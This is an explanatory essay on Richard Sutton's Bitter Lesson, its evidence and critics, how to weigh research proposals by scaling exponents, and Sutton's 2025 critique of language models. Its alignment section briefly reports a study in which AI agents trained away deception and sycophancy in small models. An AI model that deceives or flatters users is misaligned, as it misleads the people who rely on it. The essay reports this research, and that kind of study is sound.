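# The Bitter Lesson as a guide to choosing AI research, and Richard Sutton's 2025 critique of language models

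## What the Bitter Lesson says and what it rests on

The Bitter Lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that keep improving with more computation win in the long run over methods built on human knowledge of the problem. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on his personal website, Richard Sutton (2019) drew this claim from seventy years of AI research. Sutton invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. He moved to the University of Alberta in 2003 and has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

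People now use the essay to judge research bets. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the investor Sonya Huang told Sutton that the question she may hear most in her meetings is whether something is "bitter lesson pilled", slang for an approach that improves with more computation and no further human input.

### The argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. He relies on a broader version, in which the cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, the rate he used in the Sequoia Capital interview, it grows roughly a hundredfold in ten years.

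Sutton says most researchers work as though the computing power available to them were fixed, in which case almost the only way to improve a program would be to add human knowledge. So they build in facts or structure about a problem that the system would otherwise have to learn. This built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and adding it is satisfying for someone who understands the problem. Later, progress levels off. The added knowledge complicates the program and makes it less able to use extra computation, and the people who wrote it have committed their time, and often their loyalty, to that approach. Eventually a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, a simpler method that cheap computation has made practical. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost.

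Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem able to make use of unlimited computation. A search program tries out possible courses of action and compares where they lead. More computation lets it look further ahead, but the amount needed rises steeply with each extra turn. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn, where looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating a million.

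A program that learns adjusts its own internal numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, until it performs better. In supervised learning, people label every example with the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022) describes reinforcement learning as a cycle in which an agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets a number called the reward. The agent looks for the behavior that collects the most reward over the long term. The reward measures how well things went but doesn't reveal the correct action. Language models mostly begin with a third kind of learning called pretraining, the largest stage of their training, in which they learn to predict mostly human-written text.

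### The four cases

In chess, most researchers before 1997 wanted to capture what people understand about the special structure of the game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, examined about 200 million positions a second on special hardware. It combined this search with human knowledge of chess, so Sutton oversimplifies when he presents its win as a defeat of knowledge by search. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, attribute part of its success to a complex evaluation function (the formula that scores a position) and a database of grandmaster games. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen notes that the formula had roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on deep knowledge of chess. One of these, on the value of a rook whose path a pawn partly blocks, was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

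Later developments support Sutton better. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, removed its handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1 and now relies on neural networks instead. Hand-written chess knowledge was eventually displaced, but some twenty years after the match Sutton cites. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach, tried in 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He also points out that "ultimately", the word Sutton's thesis depends on, could mean five years or a hundred. The lack of a timescale is a serious gap for anyone funding a project with an end date.

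Go followed chess about two decades later. Researchers used human knowledge and the game's special features to avoid searching, because Go has far more possible continuations. Thompson and colleagues count 400 positions that can result from one move by each player in chess, and more than 130,000 in Go. In 2006 a new kind of search, which samples possible continuations instead of trying to cover them all, brought a large improvement. AlphaGo added a learned estimate of who is winning, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. This progress required computation, but researchers also had to find a form of search that could use it.

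Speech recognition is a cleaner example. In the 1970s, the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models. These statistical models treat speech as sounds produced by a sequence of unseen states, and they needed much more computation. Deep learning later displaced much of that approach, using even less human knowledge and very large training sets.

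In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges, solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Deep neural networks replaced all of these. Sutton grants that the networks keep a little structure, namely convolution and certain invariances. Convolution, which is also built-in knowledge, applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so that the network can recognize a cat in the left corner as readily as in the right.

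### From the history to the advice

Readers often confuse the essay's historical claim with its advice. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically done worse than those relying on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's own advice falls somewhere between the two. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He thinks they should build in only "meta-methods" that let a system discover that complexity for itself.

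Four cases are not enough to support this. They show that particular bodies of knowledge lost, not that every kind will. Convolution is a good test because it encodes one of the symmetries on Sutton's list. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tried doing without it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and must learn almost all the spatial relations between them. After training on the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, it scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. With 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best of them.

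So far this fits Sutton's pattern. But in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) gave convolutional networks comparable amounts of computation and found that they matched the reported performance of Vision Transformers. Convolution, which had helped when data were scarce, did no visible harm when they were plentiful, and performance did not plateau as Sutton's third step predicts.

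Physics is a harder case for the Bitter Lesson. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialized machine learning, describes work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. They compared scaling exponents, which measure how fast a method's error falls as computation grows, and found that networks with the relevant physical symmetries built in kept their advantage as scale increased. This is probably because a symmetry of nature is exact, while a rule of thumb about rooks is an approximation that a learner can improve on. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who similarly says that the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically.

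Sutton is more moderate than many who cite him. In the essay, he wrote that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to, because researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other. The lesson is therefore partly a claim about how researchers behave. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not hold for the next seventy years. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital about a post in which he had tried to put the lesson into 26 words. Its gist was that researchers should avoid the distraction of human knowledge and focus on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. He added that this still leaves room for "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale.

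There is decent evidence that such algorithms matter. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made pretraining language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much extra computation it then needed. Most of the improvements were minor and helped about equally at every size. The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older network that reads text in sequence, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one, so its advantage grew with computation. This switch and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data together account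 for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure depends heavily on extrapolation, because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

### How much of the progress came from computation

Sutton's four examples are weak evidence because he chose them himself. Thompson and colleagues offer more systematic evidence. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and measured how much of the variation in performance follows the variation in computing power, taken on a logarithmic scale. They then repeated the analysis on the changes from one record to the next as a check, since any two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate, whether or not one drives the other.

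| Field | Gain with ten times the computation | Variation explained | Variation explained, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% | 37% at 3 days, 8% or less beyond |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% (5 data points) | 95% (4 data points) |
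| Oil exploration (BP only) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the time trend | 18% |

The figures in the last column are much less impressive than those in the column before it. Thompson and colleagues reply that this is a very strict test, because programmers need time to exploit a new machine, and that their causal claim rests on experiments within each field. Weather forecasters, for instance, let a calculation run for longer than the schedule allows and check whether the forecast improves. That seems a fair defense of the view that computation matters. It gives less support to the exact percentages, which also include the effects of any changes to the algorithms needed to use the new computing power.

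These numbers are also limited as evidence for the Bitter Lesson because the study measures computation against everything else, while Sutton contrasts general methods with built-in knowledge. Weather models solve equations from physics, and seismic surveys for oil solve wave equations. Both improved enormously with computation even though they are full of human knowledge. The study therefore supports Sutton's premise that growing computation drives progress, but it doesn't settle whether built-in knowledge gets in the way, as he concludes.

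### Brooks and Marcus

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design the network and the training procedure, and they collect and label the training images. Brooks considered labeling just as much a way of building in knowledge, because the labels encode what the system should learn. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including human work, electricity and money.

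Brooks was wrong about some of this. He expected that making a network learn what convolution provides would increase the computation needed for learning by "many orders of magnitude". Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their best Vision Transformer with about a quarter of the computation that a leading convolutional network had needed, and it was slightly more accurate. Brooks is right that researchers still rely on human ingenuity. Contributors to Stockfish 18, the 2026 version of the chess program, devised a new network architecture for it even though its training data included more than 100 billion positions. Sutton can accept this, since he asks for clever algorithms himself. The labels are harder to reconcile with his argument, because they carry knowledge of the particular problem and people must produce more of them for each new task.

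Brooks's worry about cost also remains partly valid. He warned that Moore's law was slowing, but computation for AI kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount used to train notable models rose 4.1-fold a year. A doubling every eighteen months gives only about 1.6-fold a year, so much of the rest must have come from bigger budgets, which may not keep growing.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected to Sutton's choice of examples. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) observed that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended problems, while common sense is open-ended. He had given GPT-2, a language model of the time, a prompt about clothes left at the dry cleaners and not yet picked up, and it placed them "at my mom's house". Given a prompt about six frogs on a log, of which two leave and three join, it answered seventeen. Marcus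 concluded that computation alone would keep giving patchy results in open-ended domains, and that AI needed explicit knowledge and internal models of the world.

This failed as a forecast. Far larger models of the same general type now handle such questions routinely, and by 2025, as Patel reminded Sutton, language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton admitted to Patel that the success of neural networks at language had surprised him, because language had seemed different. He has since asked whether models that learn from human writing fit the Bitter Lesson at all.

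Marcus's objection is better as a point about evidence. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and in speech recognition, anyone can check a transcript against a recording. Search and learning both need this kind of signal to turn computation into progress. When a project has no easy way to tell a good result from a bad one, the four cases give little reason to expect that more computation will be enough.

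## How to test a research proposal against the lesson

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that researchers at the leading labs use Sutton's essay to filter ideas. They routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", and treat the answer as a proxy for whether it will work or is even worth pursuing. This test is quick but crude. Karpathy also points out that people shape today's language models at every stage of training, so a strict yes-or-no version would reject the methods these researchers work on. Someone deciding whether to back a project needs to know how much human input it requires and how soon a more general method could overtake it.

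### Four questions to ask

1. **What human input does the method need?** This means everything people supply, including the labels they attach to examples, the rewards they define and the practice tasks they build, as well as any rules they write into the program.
2. **Can that input grow with computation?** A symmetry that someone writes into a network once costs no further work, however large the network gets. Labels usually do, because people have to produce more of them for more training. A program that checks proofs can give feedback for as long as the computer runs.
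3. **How does performance change across several compute budgets?** A comparison at one budget measures today's gap but can't reveal whether it is closing. Runs at several budgets, with equal care taken in tuning each method, give a rough scaling exponent for each.
4. **By what date does the funder need the result?** Sutton's "long run" has no length, so the funder has to supply one.

Testing at several budgets takes the most resources, and people will be tempted to skip it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show the danger. A new network design might save only a tenth of the computation in a run of 10^20 operations, yet make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A team that tested it only on small runs would probably drop it.

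Small runs can also give the wrong exponent. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential rule for dividing computation between the size of a language model and the amount of text used to train it, but the rule gave too little weight to text. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models behind the rule and to parameters left out of the count. Gains from separate ideas also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements one at a time, multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older network, but all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold saving. A proposal to double efficiency may therefore deliver much less when combined with the methods a lab already uses.

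### How long a rival needs to catch up

An invented example shows how the exponent and the deadline fit together. Suppose a method with built-in knowledge competes with a more general rival. At today's budget the rival makes k times as many errors, but its scaling exponent is larger by d. If C is the computation available, as a multiple of today's, and g is the first method's exponent, then

- error with built-in knowledge = a × C^(−g)
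- error of the rival = k × a × C^(−(g + d))

where a is the first method's error today. The two are equal when C^d = k, so the rival catches up once computation has grown by a factor of k^(1/d).

| Starting gap (k) | Exponent advantage (d) | Growth needed | Years if compute doubles every 18 months | Every 9 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 38-fold | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
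| 2 | 0.10 | 2^10, about a thousandfold | 15 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2^20, about a millionfold | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2^40, about a trillionfold | 60 | 30 | 20 |

The six-month column uses a rate close to the historical growth for notable models, and the eighteen-month column uses Sutton's rate. A university group with a flat budget depends mostly on cheaper chips, so it should use the slower columns.

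The crossing date is very sensitive to d, because halving d squares the growth in compute needed. If the starting gap is twofold and compute doubles every nine months, reducing d from 0.10 to 0.05 moves the crossing from 7.5 years away to 15. Few pilot studies can measure an exponent precisely enough to tell those values apart. But pilot studies can often show that the crossing lies well beyond a three-year grant, which is enough for many decisions.

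The rival may also never catch up, because the formula assumes that it can always get more data. Say the method with built-in knowledge starts at 10% error with an exponent of 0.20, and the rival starts at 20% with an exponent of 0.25. The formula predicts that their error rates will meet at about 0.6%, after computation grows a millionfold. But suppose the rival has used up all the useful data by the time its error reaches 5%. That happens after computation grows 256-fold, and adding more no longer helps. By then the other method is at 3.3%, and it stays ahead as long as its own data last. The finite supply of human writing raises the same problem for language models.

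### A real test: building in symmetry

Symmetry is a good test case because Sutton lists it among the things researchers should not build in. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while a network with the symmetry built in does not.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, ran an early systematic comparison between a standard Transformer and one with the symmetries of three-dimensional space built in. They gave each network two moments from a simulation of solid objects falling and colliding, and trained it to predict the next. At every training budget, from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, the symmetric network had roughly half the error of the standard one.

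The standard Transformer had the slightly larger exponent, 0.268 against 0.236. If extended, the two fitted curves would cross near 10^27 operations, about a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. That figure is only a guess, because the 95% confidence intervals for the exponents (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267) largely overlap. The data are also consistent with no crossing, and Brehmer and colleagues declined to extrapolate.

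Two other results weaken the case for building the symmetry in. Two networks with the same theoretical operation count could differ as much as tenfold in actual training time, and the symmetric one used the hardware less efficiently. At the standard Transformer's exponent, halving the error takes about thirteen times the computation, so a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the symmetric network's advantage. The symmetric network also did far better when data were scarce, but the standard one closed that gap when it trained for thousands of passes on randomly moved and rotated copies of the examples. This technique, known as data augmentation, still relies on human knowledge of the symmetry, but it puts that knowledge into the data, and a computer can generate as many copies as needed.

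A year later, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) got a stronger result on molecules in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million samples. The last column of the table below follows from their scaling exponents.

| Network | Geometry built in | Scaling exponent | Computation needed to halve the error |
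|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| MC-EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 6 times |

Here the built-in knowledge improved the exponent, so the unconstrained network fell further behind as budgets grew. The fitted curves for GemNet-OC and eSEN cross at around 10^16 operations. GemNet-OC has the lower error below that point, but eSEN, which has the richer symmetry, does better above it. This is close to the reverse of Sutton's pattern, and anyone who had compared them only on small runs would have picked GemNet-OC, the worse model at larger budgets.

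The four networks differ in more than their symmetry, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from symmetry alone. Some of it probably does, since eSEN's exponent also rose when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it more detailed geometric quantities and kept the rest of the design the same. They also tried penalizing an unconstrained network whenever it broke the symmetry, but this did not change the exponent and took six times as much compute per example.

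They then deliberately limited the data by training on 1% of the samples for 100 passes. The unconstrained network no longer improved steadily. Training it on rotated copies of the samples restored that improvement, with the same exponent as before (about 0.14), but eSEN's lead still grew.

The two studies differ on whether symmetry changes the exponent or only the starting gap. They used different tasks and kinds of network, and both worked at a tiny fraction of the scale of a leading language model. Still, for a project on molecular forces with a deadline in the next several years, the evidence clearly favors building the symmetry in. This result doesn't extend to proposals that build in a rule of thumb, because rules of thumb, unlike symmetries of nature, are not exact.

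### Two ways to misuse the lesson

Recent history at Anthropic goes against the view, which people sometimes take from the lesson, that researchers should only add computation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on dividing computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In 2024 Brehmer and colleagues put the largest language models at about 10^25 operations, so most of these Claude models used less than ten times as much computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, or 36-fold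 over two years.

Computation remains important even as algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency at the compute budgets of 2023, but they estimate that all the known improvements together give less than a hundredfold gain at small budgets. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A good algorithmic proposal should therefore include enough computation to test the idea at the scale where it is supposed to help.

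The opposite mistake is to reject work because it won't last. Built-in knowledge can still be worth using for someone who needs an answer in two years, even if a general method will overtake it in eight. For example, in *The Illusion of Replacement*, Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three widely cited systems for predicting time series. The resulting systems were far smaller and needed up to a thousand times less computing time, yet they matched or beat the originals.

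Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make a more general case for specialized systems. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best on every possible problem. The theorem supports their case less than it seems to, because it counts endless problems with no pattern in them, while real problems have a good deal in common. Their better argument is that a system covering many unrelated tasks uses capacity on all of them, so a buyer who needs only one task pays for the rest.

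Some research isn't meant to improve performance. The models that Gundlach and colleagues trained were far too small for practical use, but the experiments helped explain where a decade of progress came from. The funder of such a project should ask what decision its results would change, since it makes little sense to ask whether the project follows the bitter lesson.

### Applying the lesson to alignment research

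Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, faces the same choice between human design and computation. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, a researcher can design a tool by hand to detect one particular concept, or train a second network to describe the first one's activity. Under the Bitter Lesson, the trained tool seems the better choice because it can improve with more data and computation. But training requires a way to score the descriptions, and nobody has a set of correct descriptions of a large network's activity to score them against, so a wrong description that reads well might score highly. The case for trained tools is therefore strongest where researchers can check the answers, for instance by planting a known behavior in a network and seeing whether the tool finds it.

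Computation can already do a lot when a score exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, and checked the model's scores on several safety tests. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the GPU, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

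The contest was uneven, so this result doesn't establish that search beats human knowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The agents also relied heavily on what people already knew. Each run began with a survey of published methods, and on sycophancy 98% of the agents' proposals followed a single approach that built on earlier human work. In a single trial without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% with it. But starting from a researcher's idea made no clear difference, as thirty runs that did so performed about as well as thirty that didn't.

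People had also chosen the tests, and their choices mattered a great deal. When the agents worked toward a single test, their improvements did not carry over to others. When they worked toward three to five tests per failure, the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Good tests are therefore attractive to fund, because agents can then use cheap computation to make progress on them.

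Much of alignment research has no such tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on hard-to-check questions could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system tried to sabotage the work. More computation would then produce more research and more confidence without making the conclusions more reliable.

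Choosing between proposals is itself one of these hard-to-check tasks. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had safety researchers score AI-written research proposals and kept 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Almost all the models scored statistically close to guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models is unreliable.

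Models may also be too generous when judging proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether they can recognize unsound machine-learning proposals. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, caught only 5.4% of the proposals that experts had marked as weak. Harsher instructions raised this to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the good proposals.

Human reviewers are not very reliable either. Before any discussion, the researchers in the TASTE study agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues excluded weakly held judgments. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one person had misread the proposal. A funder who relies on reviewers should have them discuss a proposal before settling on a score, and should give little weight to judgments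 that reviewers don't hold strongly.

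## Sutton's 2025 argument that language models fail the test, and the replies

Researchers at the leading labs mostly assume that language models follow the Bitter Lesson, because the models improve with more computation. Sutton questioned this assumption in his interview with Patel, published on 26 September 2025.

In the episode's title, Patel says that Sutton thinks language models are "a dead end". Patel also uses the phrase in his introduction, but Sutton never uses it in the interview. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, also attributes the phrase to Sutton, without saying when he used it.

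Sutton's own statements were more qualified. He called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the Bitter Lesson, because they use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge. He added that "in some ways it's a classic case", meaning that they resemble the approaches built on human knowledge that lost, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example, because the internet let them scale enormously but will eventually hold them back. At MIT that May, he said "We just have to see" whether an opposing approach supersedes them. He also calls them an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimates is a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

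His case against them has several parts, and some are much stronger than others.

### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton says that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, people have a model of the world, and the language model copies their words. A true world model, in his sense, predicts the consequences of an action and changes when the prediction turns out wrong.

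Patel replied that a network could hardly predict trillions of words without some grasp of what they describe. He added that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton granted that it would answer well, but said the user's actual response would not surprise it or lead it to adjust. Patel then pointed out that models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's reaction to it.

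This is accurate about a model in use, but less so about pretraining. The training text includes people's replies, laboratory results and the outcomes of court cases, so the network often has to predict how someone or something responded, but it never sees the results of its own actions. Researchers can test how much this limits its abilities, for instance by asking it to predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody had run when training ended.

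Patel makes a related point in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 4 October 2025). He accepts that developers don't specifically train a language model to predict the effects of its actions. But he thinks Sutton defines "world model" by the process Sutton believes is necessary to build one, when the term should describe what a system can do.

### Whether a language model has a goal

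Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. He sees no equivalent in predicting text, because a prediction doesn't influence the text that arrives. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, and so no standard for checking a model's knowledge.

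Patel's best reply was that developers can give a model the goal of solving hard math problems and reward it for correct answers, as they did with the models that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model has, in some way, the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, while it has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

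That concession removes much of this part of the argument. Sutton's description still fits pretraining, but developers now follow it with a lot of reinforcement learning, including on programming, where code either works or fails. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more broadly that Sutton departs from the ordinary meanings of words, and that this leads him to claim language models have no goals and aren't intelligent. The objection is fair wherever Sutton infers a limit on what models can do from a definition alone.

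The narrower complaint that people supply the goals still stands. Patel himself describes the practice environments as playgrounds that humans furnish to teach particular skills. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build them for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He doubts that this approach has a future if a human-like learner is close. Rogers reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argues that this stage of training takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining does. If every new skill needs its own environment, human input has to grow along with what the models can do.

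Sutton's own agents would need a reward too. He says it can be anything, such as winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel, ideally with an added reward for understanding the environment better. Patel asked how an agent could learn from a reward ten years away, like the sale of a startup. Sutton answered with temporal difference learning, a technique he invented, in which the agent keeps an estimate of the final outcome. Capturing a piece in chess raises the estimate, and the rise immediately rewards the capture. Karpathy did not find this compelling for a startup, and suspects that people do something other than reinforcement learning in that case.

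### Learning that stops when use begins

Developers normally fix a language model's weights before release, so using the model doesn't change them. Sutton thinks this can't work in the long run because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and his co-founder at Oak Lab, wrote a paper on the idea. He gives the example of the two largest AI systems in the world, which could not fully model each other because they would be equally complex. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. A new employee, for instance, becomes useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught in advance.

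Patel replied that models already adapt within a conversation. A model working on a mathematics problem may identify its approach as wrong and try another. Karpathy adds that agents can keep written notes from one session to the next. Such notes could easily record a client's preferences. The big world hypothesis therefore implies that a useful agent must take in new information, but not that the information must go into its weights.

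The best argument for changing the weights comes from *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. It distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. It argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years a fifteen-year-old needs to become a leading expert, just as no amount of text in the context window (what a model can read at once) would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

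The post illustrates this with a network that learns to imitate a game-playing program while the program improves over a million rounds of training. Once the network's weights are frozen, it would have to reproduce what the program achieved by repeatedly changing its own weights. The post presents this as an opinion about what today's networks can do, without an experiment to settle it. One commenter replied that an agent with a database can keep acquiring facts indefinitely. Another pointed to a February 2026 method from the company Sakana AI, in which a second network generates small weight changes almost instantly.

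Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that continual learning is a distinct ability. He thinks the important difference is sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. According to Patel's reflection, a language model rewarded only for the final outcome learns roughly one bit per attempt, although an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Sutton's proposed agent would also learn from everything it observes along the way, by predicting the result of each action.

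The strongest part of Sutton's case is that language models lack continual learning, and his main critics largely accept it. Patel calls this a genuine gap. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Karpathy as saying in October 2025, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

Javed acknowledged to Sequoia Capital, however, that the coding tool Cursor uses data from its users to update the weights of its Tab model and, he thought, its Composer model. He complained that Cursor makes one update from a large batch of users, so nobody can teach their own copy something specific. Updating a model on one user's examples as they arrive leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the network had already learned.

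Sutton and Javed believe better algorithms can solve this problem. When the investor Sonya Huang asked whether those algorithms could be used in language models, Javed said "absolutely", as long as developers trained a new model with them from the start. That is a good reason to fund research on continual learning, but not much of a reason to abandon language models.

### The limits of human data

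Sutton expects language models to scale "up to the limits of the Internet" and then lose to systems that collect further data by acting. He had made the same case in Singapore in June 2025, saying that truly intelligent AI needs a greater source of data that is experiential, not static, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Patel thought that even supporters of language models would agree that most future computation will go into learning from experience. These supporters disagree with Sutton about where that learning should start.

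Language models may take longer to run out of training data than Sutton implies. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Andrew Trask estimates that leading models train on 100 to 200 terabytes of data, while the world has digitized about 180 zettabytes, roughly a billion times as much. Much of the useful part is in hospital records, company databases and other private collections. But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, since the total must include a lot of video, duplicate files and machine logs. The owners of medical records also have good reasons not to share them.

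Rogers raises a problem for Sutton's alternative. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but people have to write texts, and much of what a language model must capture is human knowledge, which keeps changing. She concludes that dependence on people is unavoidable in this field. An agent that learned customer service from experience would still need customers, and its mistakes would affect them. Sutton could reply that such an agent at least gathers data by doing its job, without anyone preparing a dataset. Even so, it could gather data only as fast as customers dealt with it. His argument is more convincing in areas where a system can easily try many things and observe the results itself.

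### Synthetic data and the self-driving car

If human writing runs out, developers could generate more training data by computer. Huang asked Sutton whether this synthetic data counts as a general method that uses computation. Sutton said no and called it "just a big mistake".

Javed's reason was that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good, since a program can easily produce data that makes a model worse. Huang suggested that developers could measure which dataset improves the model more, but Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. The drone could learn this by flying, while making a synthetic dataset would first require experts who understood the problem.

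Sutton's reason was the big world hypothesis. A person writes a small program to generate the data, so the data describes a small world. It will leave out details such as the wear in a robot's motors, and it can't contain what another person is thinking. Sutton said he had come to talk to his hosts about investing, and that no simulation could tell him what they were thinking. He and Javed were promoting a company built on the alternative.

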